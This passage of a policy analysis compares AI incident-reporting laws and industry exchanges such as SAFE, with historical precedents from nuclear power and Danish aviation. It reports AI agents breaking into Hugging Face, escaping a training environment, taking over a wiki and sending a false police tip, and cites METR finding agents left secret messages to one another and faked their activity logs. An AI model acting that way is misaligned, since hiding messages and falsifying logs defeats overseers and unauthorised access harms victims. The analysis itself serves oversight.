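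| Rule broken (*F* = 10) | 0.01 | 1,060 | 60 |

The first row shows the main advantage of a duty to report. A developer that broke no rule gains nothing from a waiver, but a penalty for silence still gives it a reason to report. The second row shows the limit of this advantage, since the penalty must be ten times as large if outsiders have only one chance in a hundred of discovering the event.

A legislature that wants reports of near misses therefore needs a way to find those that developers don't disclose, such as audits or log-keeping rules. Advocates expect this to get harder. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every developer of the most capable models. She told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing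 AI's worst harms*, 2026).

The last two rows show why an authority may need to be lenient even when reporting is compulsory. If it fully punishes every violation that developers report, the penalty for not reporting has to be enormous.

### The duties in December 2026

California and the European Union already require some developers to report incidents, and New York will from January. The EU does so through its AI Act, and the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers that sign it can meet the Act's requirements.

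| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", of which the law lists four kinds | A "critical safety incident", defined in terms close to California's | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
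| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, the police or another public safety authority | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
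| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Near misses | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. The law provides for outside audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An auditor could find an event that the developer had not reported, but the audit would be a weak check on a developer whose framework promised little.

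None of these duties keeps reports away from enforcers. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, which protects the company from newspapers and rivals. But the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, so they could still reach an enforcer. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines.

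California's maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small. It is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least 15 times as much.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

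The statute's definition explains most of this. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event.
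- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could only have qualified under the fourth heading. Whether it did is a closer call than Snow's statement suggests. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking and arguably was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. A state official would still have had to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and reasonable officials could disagree.

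Snow announced the state's view 16 days before METR published its findings, which were the evidence most relevant to the fourth heading. This is a general problem with thresholds that depend on what a model did and why, because an authority may need a full account of an event to know whether it was entitled to one. California could still act by another route, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach.

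SB 53 was the product of two rounds of compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, although he has an obvious interest in saying so. He then wrote SB 53, and legislators narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, their changes included removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and deleting the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation.

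A narrow definition is therefore partly a political choice, and a legislature could choose a wider one. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but since the breach has called for a stronger SB 53.

The European duty worked better in this case. OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, probably because the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody has died. LB.ua, citing Euronews, says the Commission received an official report from OpenAI and began an investigation, but its wording doesn't make clear whether that report concerned Hugging Face or the wiki.

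### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, starts from these gaps. It points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, companies' own disclosures, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It also finds that the EU's rules, which did produce a notification, do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Kara makes seven recommendations:

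1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover events that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of telling whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours, which are arrangements that shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports.
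7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The proposals on attribution and data are less striking than the others but may matter most. OpenAI took at least a week to conclude that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and two researchers had to infer who was behind the wiki's edits from usernames and server logs. If victims could tell immediately whose agent had accessed their systems, a developer would have much less chance of keeping an intrusion quiet, and a penalty for silence could deter developers without being enormous.

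Kara wants both a duty to report and protection for those who comply. This fits the calculation above, in which leniency reduces the penalty needed to make a duty work. The usual contrast between compulsory and confidential reporting is too simple, because a legislature could require near-miss reports and still limit what an enforcer may do with them.

The hardest part of compulsory reporting would be defining a near miss. A filter may block agents' requests thousands of times a day, and an authority that received a report of every block would struggle to find the important ones. The federal guidance of October 2026, with its test of a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk", is a possible starting point, but it was written for voluntary use. There are few established schemes to copy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined 24 countries and found that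 fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The White House demands disclosure

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in early September the Trump administration's framework for overseeing advanced AI had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their unreleased models had caused. On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

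Clayton explained the thinking on 17 October: "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He recalled that the task force had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and prevent a repetition. A body like NASA's could have given the same advice, but Anthropic would have had less reason to follow it.

But the demand has no clear legal force. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios' account, notes that the task force called reporting a national security duty, but that the account names no sanction or way of checking compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October without discussing any new laws or rules. The charter's adoption started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February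 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Clayton has said that the task force is considering compulsory reporting.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, is responsible for designing the reporting process, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions). A senior defence official is well placed to respond to an attack but is far from a neutral recipient of developers' reports. The AI agencies' voluntary guidance provides separate channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, so a developer might also have to decide which part of the government to tell.

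By early December the Trump administration had moved further on audits than on reporting. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that an independent committee to oversee the companies' control teams is due to meet by 31 January. Both steps follow from the voluntary accord several AI companies signed with Trump in September.

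### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would give a federal authority a firmer legal basis:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
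- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require reports of AI incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours about certain imminent risks, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

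A new reporting duty can easily fail to cover the incidents it should. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, but the bill would probably not have made OpenAI report that breach. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach involved an unreleased model and began in a structured test.

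Anthropic's draft is more cautious about powers. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. No incident that developers have disclosed has come close to that threshold. A report of a smaller failure would inform the department but not allow it to halt the model. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

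This last feature matters because a weak federal duty could replace a stronger state one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preventing states from adding their own. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, but Trahan's revised version would let them keep more protective laws.

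*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two proposals that appeared in December. All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft unrelated to the industry exchange called SAFE, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

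Embedded evaluators could change reporting more than any deadline. An official who watches tests can notice a failure that the developer has missed or would rather not mention, including an attempt that a filter blocked. However, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

None of these proposals is close to passing. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump opposes measures he thinks would hold the industry back. A compulsory federal scheme may take years, although the administration can do some things without Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of what the administration already does informally. A developer that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to answer the task force's questions about its last one.

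### The call for an international registry

A national reporting duty cannot ensure that warnings reach other countries. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. CNA reports that the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep an eventually public registry of significant security incidents. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate and want developers to keep these systems disconnected from outside networks at first.

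A registry would help a victim in one country learn from an attack in another. Several of the year's cases crossed borders, including the German wiki and the Australian Medicare portal. But a registry of significant incidents would leave out most near misses, and developers might write more guardedly if they expected their entries to become public. The letter also has opponents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. That is not a reason to leave them unreported, since most accident reports describe engineering failures.

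### What advocates of separation reply

Supporters of a separate reporting body can accept that companies hide serious failures and still doubt that a legal duty to report will produce useful reports. A duty covers only the failures that the law defines. Legislators wrote SB 53 with deaths and billion-dollar losses in mind, but the failures of 2026 involved message boards, visa forms and a false tip about a murder. An open invitation to report anything worrying does not require legislators to predict what will go wrong. Many ASRS reports, for example, have nothing to do with broken rules.

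Legislators could write a broader definition, as Kara recommends, but someone at the company would still have to apply it. OpenAI's claim that the wiki takeover was not a security incident shows how much discretion that leaves the company. The broader the wording, the more often a lawyer will be the first person to review an event, to decide whether it meets the definition.

Lawyers would also influence what the reports contain. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also says developers are likely to be reluctant to disclose information that increases their legal exposure, and proposes protecting them from liability that arises from taking part.

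A report on Anthropic's break-ins, for example, could truthfully attribute them to the open internet connection and leave out the misunderstanding behind it. That might satisfy a legal duty to report, and a company's lawyers would have good reason to disclose nothing more.

An authority with powers can demand documents and question staff. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research in, it limited what they could examine. Investigators with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits. But an authority can pursue only a few cases in that way. For the rest, which are likely to include most near misses, it would rely on what companies chose to write in their reports.

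A duty to report that begins when a company discovers a case can also discourage companies from looking. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip because it had gone back through old test records to look for milder cases. Under a broad duty, every such find would start a new deadline and expose the company to a possible penalty. A company that never searched would have nothing to report. Rules on preserving data would not make such a company search, but they would help an auditor catch it later.

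These objections are stronger against compulsory near-miss reports than against compulsory reports of serious harm. After serious harm, a victim usually needs to know, the facts are easier to define, and a prompt order may prevent more damage. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining compulsory and voluntary channels. American aviation already does this. Airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents, and pilots can report other safety problems to NASA.

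It would be hard to decide which AI incidents developers must report. The takeover of the German wiki looks like a control incident under the definitions that the federal agencies published in October, so reporting it would be compulsory. But OpenAI looked at the same events and concluded that it had nothing to disclose.

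## The case for an exchange run by the industry

Some technology companies want to organize near-miss reporting themselves, which they could do without waiting for legislation. They would agree on which events to report, send the reports to a jointly run exchange, and turn the lessons into tests and controls for everyone to use.

Part of their case is that only the people who run an AI system can tell what went wrong with it. Flores, who questioned companies' incentive to report in his comment on Accascina's CircleID article, gives an example from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. An agent called ROME broke out of its training environment, and a cloud firewall caught it. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps against their training records. An outside investigator would have needed both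 sets of records and a reason to compare them.

The remedies also require technical knowledge. Software companies usually respond to a security flaw by listing it in a public catalogue and issuing a patch. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that this approach does not work for an agent that finds and uses access it should not have, because there may be nothing to patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes anything about an agent that probes a boundary and fails.

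An exchange can also start quickly. The Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE, formed in late July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public. It published its draft a week later. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, the chip maker that announced the alliance, said of companies' response to SAFE, "They want to share." The alliance's members expect companies to cooperate because security teams already warn one another about attackers. American banks set up an exchange for such warnings in 1999, 16 years before Congress passed a law to protect companies that share them.

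That habit may not carry over, because a bank that warns others about fraudsters is describing someone else's crime, while a developer reporting to SAFE would often be describing an attack by its own product.

### What the SAFE draft would require

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

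Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the main terms. AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could all take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report an event if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation;
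- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

They would also report "certain near misses", a vague phrase. The federal definition of a control near-miss, published ten weeks later, could make it more specific.

The draft is clearer about intent, which "does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would have to report a break-in even if it had believed the target was simulated. That would cover Anthropic's break-ins, whatever the models had been told, and probably the takeover of the German wiki.

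The milder cases fit the triggers less well, because the triggers come from computer security. Anyone may fill in the Philadelphia police's tip form, so a model that sends a false tip has not clearly accessed anything without authorisation. The same is true of an agent that submits a visa application on a public website. SAFE's members could leave out both cases unless they defined near misses broadly.

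After a reportable event, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, its permissions and any human approvals. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions) to an aircraft's flight recorder. Good records would help a developer trace an attack to its own agents. But TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article, warns that an event that leaves none of the listed evidence may never count as an incident. A company with poor logs could then look safer than one with good logs.

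The table applies the draft's deadlines to two events from 2026, assuming the deadlines run from when the developer discovers its own role.

| Step | Deadline | Hugging Face breach | False tip to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | Immediately | 20 July | 28 September |
| Tell customers whose data may be exposed | 72 hours | 23 July | 1 October |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days | 24 July | 2 October |
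| Publish preliminary findings | 30 days | 19 August | 28 October |
| Give an update on the fix | 90 days | 18 October | 27 December |

If the tip counted, the police would have heard nine days sooner. The public would have gained less, because OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July and Anthropic its report on 9 October, both well before the draft would have required. OpenAI's full technical report came a week after the 30-day deadline, but its July statement might have satisfied a duty to publish preliminary findings.

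Both the Linux Foundation and Nvidia present ASRS as SAFE's model, but they describe it inaccurately. The Linux Foundation writes that ASRS responds to "flight accidents", and Axios reports that Boitano associated it with investigations that use flight recorders. ASRS collects people's own accounts and does not protect reports of accidents. SAFE would take reports of break-ins and near misses through the same channel and ask for the full technical record of each. In that respect it is closer to an accident investigator without legal powers than to ASRS.

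### Who has joined

SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as the current request for comments.

The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* lists Amazon and Visa among the newer members. Microsoft has contributed testing tools. In October, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more applicants.

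However, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members. These four companies were behind the year's main disclosures. If SAFE had been running since the spring with its present members, Hugging Face could have reported to it as a victim, but none of the developers responsible could have. OpenAI and Google did sign the open letter that led to the alliance. Asked why OpenAI had not joined, Weatherford said that several big companies were not signatories and pointed to the queue of applicants.

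OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, two of the other absent companies, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information).

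FINRA is an odd model for a body without government oversight. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Without such government backing, a standards authority for AI would have to rely on its members to obey it voluntarily.

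### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The four developers missing from SAFE already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members are Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2025 the six companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of the most capable models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers flaws in models (such as ways to defeat their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or preparing for incidents.

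An agent's escape from a test could count as a dangerous capability under the agreement, which mentions both hacking and autonomy. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test machines online is harder to classify, because it was a mistake in running a test and would have been dangerous with almost any capable model. But it is probably the lesson another developer could have used most easily.

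The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and says that shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. The agreement was in force throughout the failures of 2026, but Flores notes that Anthropic started checking its own logs only after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face. This is some evidence that publicity prompted a search that private sharing had not, but it is limited because the companies could not have shared failures they had not yet noticed.

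The Forum published its brief in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The Forum argues that companies should formally report serious incidents to an authority when they meet a precise legal definition, and should generally share near misses and other early signs through voluntary channels. It expects that if the law required companies to report every worrying event, officials would struggle to find the important ones and companies would become less willing to share early warnings. It also warns that companies will say less in a sharing forum if what they say there can trigger a legal duty to report.

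The worry about volume is reasonable, given how often a filter may block an agent. The Forum is also right that companies should not have to know the cause of an incident by an early deadline. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was slow to investigate.

But GovAI recommended compulsory near-miss reports four months later, and its reasons also apply to the Forum's arrangement. Only six companies read the Forum's voluntary reports, and most of them have failures of their own to explain. Hugging Face is not a member, so it would have received no warning from these reports. The Forum says it wants to admit more developers and explore sharing with governments, which would help.

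### Why a member would report

SAFE would not waive penalties for companies or give them any other legal protection. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, the draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company that kept a full record of its agent's actions could therefore have to give that record to someone who sued it.

In the earlier calculation, a company without a waiver always loses by reporting. With the original numbers, it loses 0.8, which is the cost of filing, *c*, plus the expected cost of a leak, *l*(*F* + *R*).

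An exchange could try to make up the difference by expelling members that hide events. Suppose that expulsion costs a company *E*, and that outsiders discover a hidden event with probability *q*. Reporting is then cheaper when:

*qE* > *c* + *l*(*F* + *R*)

Membership must be worth more than 8 to the company if outsiders would discover one hidden event in ten, and more than 80 if they would discover one in a hundred. If lawsuits raised the chance of a report getting out to one in ten, those figures would rise to 35 and 350.

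Membership in an industry exchange is most valuable when outsiders cannot get what members get. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and advice for everyone, which is the best outcome for safety. But companies could then use all of it without joining, and members would lose little if expelled.

Companies might still report for other reasons. Customers may prefer a supplier that belongs to SAFE, and engineers may want engineers at other companies to avoid repeating their mistakes. Soriano's remark about companies wanting to share is some evidence of goodwill, but he was describing the response to a draft that nobody yet had to follow.

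### Who would control the findings

SAFE also lacks a custodian independent of its members. The alliance itself would analyse the reports, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation replies that the exchange would be governed independently and that no single company or part of the industry would control its findings.

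This would guard against domination by a company such as Nvidia, which sells chips to many developers and would rather not embarrass its customers. It would do less to counter interests that most members share, such as avoiding regulation. The mixed membership is a better safeguard, because Hugging Face has been a victim and Visa has good reason to want candid accounts of agents that might handle its customers' payments.

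Members would also have some influence over what the public learns. According to the draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, they would publish their preliminary findings "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A cautious lawyer can find a legal constraint in most failures, so Accascina wants someone other than the company involved to make the final decision on publication.

His broader objection is about legitimacy. He compares SAFE with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. ICANN grew out of a 1998 US government policy paper, to which Accascina contributed. He writes that private leadership made ICANN fast and technically competent, but that its founders assumed they could add international accountability later, which took until 2016. He fears that SAFE will repeat the mistake. By the end of a trial period, its founding members would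 have settled the incident categories and learned to trust one another, and countries that joined later would have to accept their choices.

He would therefore give public institutions a role from the start. The OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, and United Nations bodies could help define incidents, design tests and distribute lessons with identifying details removed. They would have no veto and no access to confidential reports.

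Accascina used to work for the UN and is arguing for a larger role for institutions like it. Still, he is right that the power to define an incident matters, as OpenAI's decision about the German wiki shows. His proposal would probably make SAFE's lessons more widely useful, but it would not give companies a reason to report, and the members would still hold the reports.

### The nuclear industry's institute

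The most developed precedent for an industry-run scheme is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve there had stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made much the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, and the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

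A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. The team grades the plant and reports in confidence to the company's chief executive. INPO also collects accounts of failures and near misses and circulates the lessons. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that the companies cared about one another's performance because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the industry.

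Insurance and regulation also reinforced the peer pressure behind INPO. Reactor owners must carry insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. In the calculation above, this makes *E* very large. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can also close a plant.

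Rees describes how much that power mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had recognised the plant's management problems and criticised them for years, but it could not by itself make the company fix them. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company replaced its top executives.

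Even with such support, peer review can miss serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had grown for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats who receives reports and whether to enforce reporting as separate choices. The separation is useful because an industry body, such as INPO, can hold the confidential information while an insurer and a regulator give companies a reason to cooperate. Neither insurers nor regulators yet put pressure on AI developers to join SAFE, and developers can run a test without insurance or a licence.

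A safety body based on INPO can be less independent than the original, as happened in the oil industry. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a national commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but warned against placing it within the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. The industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety there anyway. SAFE may face the same conflict of interest. Weatherford told an audience in Prague that, with new AI laws under discussion, Nvidia wanted the alliance "to get ahead of the conversation".

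### What rivals may tell one another

INPO's founders also lost little by sharing information, because most American electricity companies then sold power in their own protected territories. AI developers compete directly, and competition law limits what they can agree on or disclose to one another.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges between rivals of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as the signs of an attack and defences against it. Information about prices, output, customers, costs and business plans is more sensitive, and the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the capabilities of AI models, the pace of development or release dates.

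A near-miss report can easily contain both safety lessons and commercially sensitive information. A full report on the Hugging Face breach would have helped other developers protect their tests, but it would also have revealed what OpenAI's unreleased model could do. If OpenAI had also reported that it had delayed a release to fix the problem, its rivals would have learned something about its plans.

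Officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Companies can also ask the department to review an arrangement before they start it.

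Lawyers recommend that members of an exchange define its purpose narrowly, keep sensitive business information out of it and continue to make their own decisions. Members should also consider whom they exclude. The alliance vets applicants, and a small developer it rejected could suffer if only members received important warnings.

An independent custodian would make several of these safeguards easier to apply, because it could read the full report, remove what rivals should not know and pass on only the lesson. But some responses would still carry legal risk. Each member could follow the exchange's advice to check whether its test machines were online without legal difficulty, but if the members agreed to suspend a type of training until all of them had fixed a problem, they would be coordinating the pace of development.

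## Whether protection from punishment brings more and earlier reports

Supporters of a reporting body expect more reports, and earlier ones, if nobody can punish the reporter. Supporters of a legal duty to report expect companies to stay quiet unless they face a penalty for it. Aviation, railways, hospitals and environmental regulators have tried both approaches, and some of them counted the reports they received.

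### The Danish law of 2001

In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were withholding reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. They feared sanctions, especially if they were partly to blame, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television, a parliamentary committee asked the industry to explain, and a new law took effect in August 2001.

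The law forbids prosecuting or disciplining a controller, pilot or mechanic over an event they report within 72 hours. Anyone who reveals the reporter's identity commits an offence. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, or misuse of drugs or alcohol. An employer can still order retraining or take someone off duty if a report casts doubt on their competence.

Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, 20 of them in the first 24 hours. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* quotes these figures from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), written by an international group of airlines, unions and regulators, compares the 980 with 15 in the previous year, which would be a 65-fold increase.

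The comparison is misleading. Before the law, controllers reported only losses of separation, whereas the 980 reports also covered matters such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. The fairer comparison is between losses of separation before and after:

| Type of report | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers | About 15 a year, all of them losses of separation | 980 in the first year |
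| Losses of separation | About 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year |
| Pilots' reports of operational problems | Baseline not given | More than 75 per cent higher |

Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled. GAIN dates the increase to the first year, and Hudson dates it to two years after the law. The pilots' figure comes from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. Pilots were already filing reports before 2001, without protection from prosecutors or the press, which may be why their reports increased less.

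The tripling of reports cannot be credited to protection alone, because the same law made it an offence not to report. Naviair's own efforts may also have contributed. It wrote to every controller, held briefings, accepted reports electronically and set up a department with six investigators, who shared their conclusions with the controllers who had reported. Twice a year, controllers met in groups to discuss past events using radar replays. Reporting may also have risen because of an accident two months after the law took effect, when a Scandinavian Airlines jet bound for Copenhagen hit a small plane that had strayed onto a runway in Milan, killing 118 people.

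The law also made it harder to hide a mistake, because pilots and controllers both had to report. A controller could keep a close pass hidden only if the crews also said nothing. SKYbrary explains that a pilot's report could not incriminate a controller who had reported the same event. This protection did not cover controllers who had stayed silent. Some of the new reports may therefore have come from people who expected someone else to report the event.

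New Zealand is a rough comparison, because it had compulsory reporting with weaker protection. According to GAIN, New Zealand's aviation authority had chosen to take legal action only over reckless behaviour. But the law still made it an offence to be careless or to cause "unnecessary danger", and the authority believed that this made many people hesitate to report. The authority gave no counts to support this. Still, its experience resembles the FAA's in 1975, when pilots did not trust the FAA's promise of leniency.

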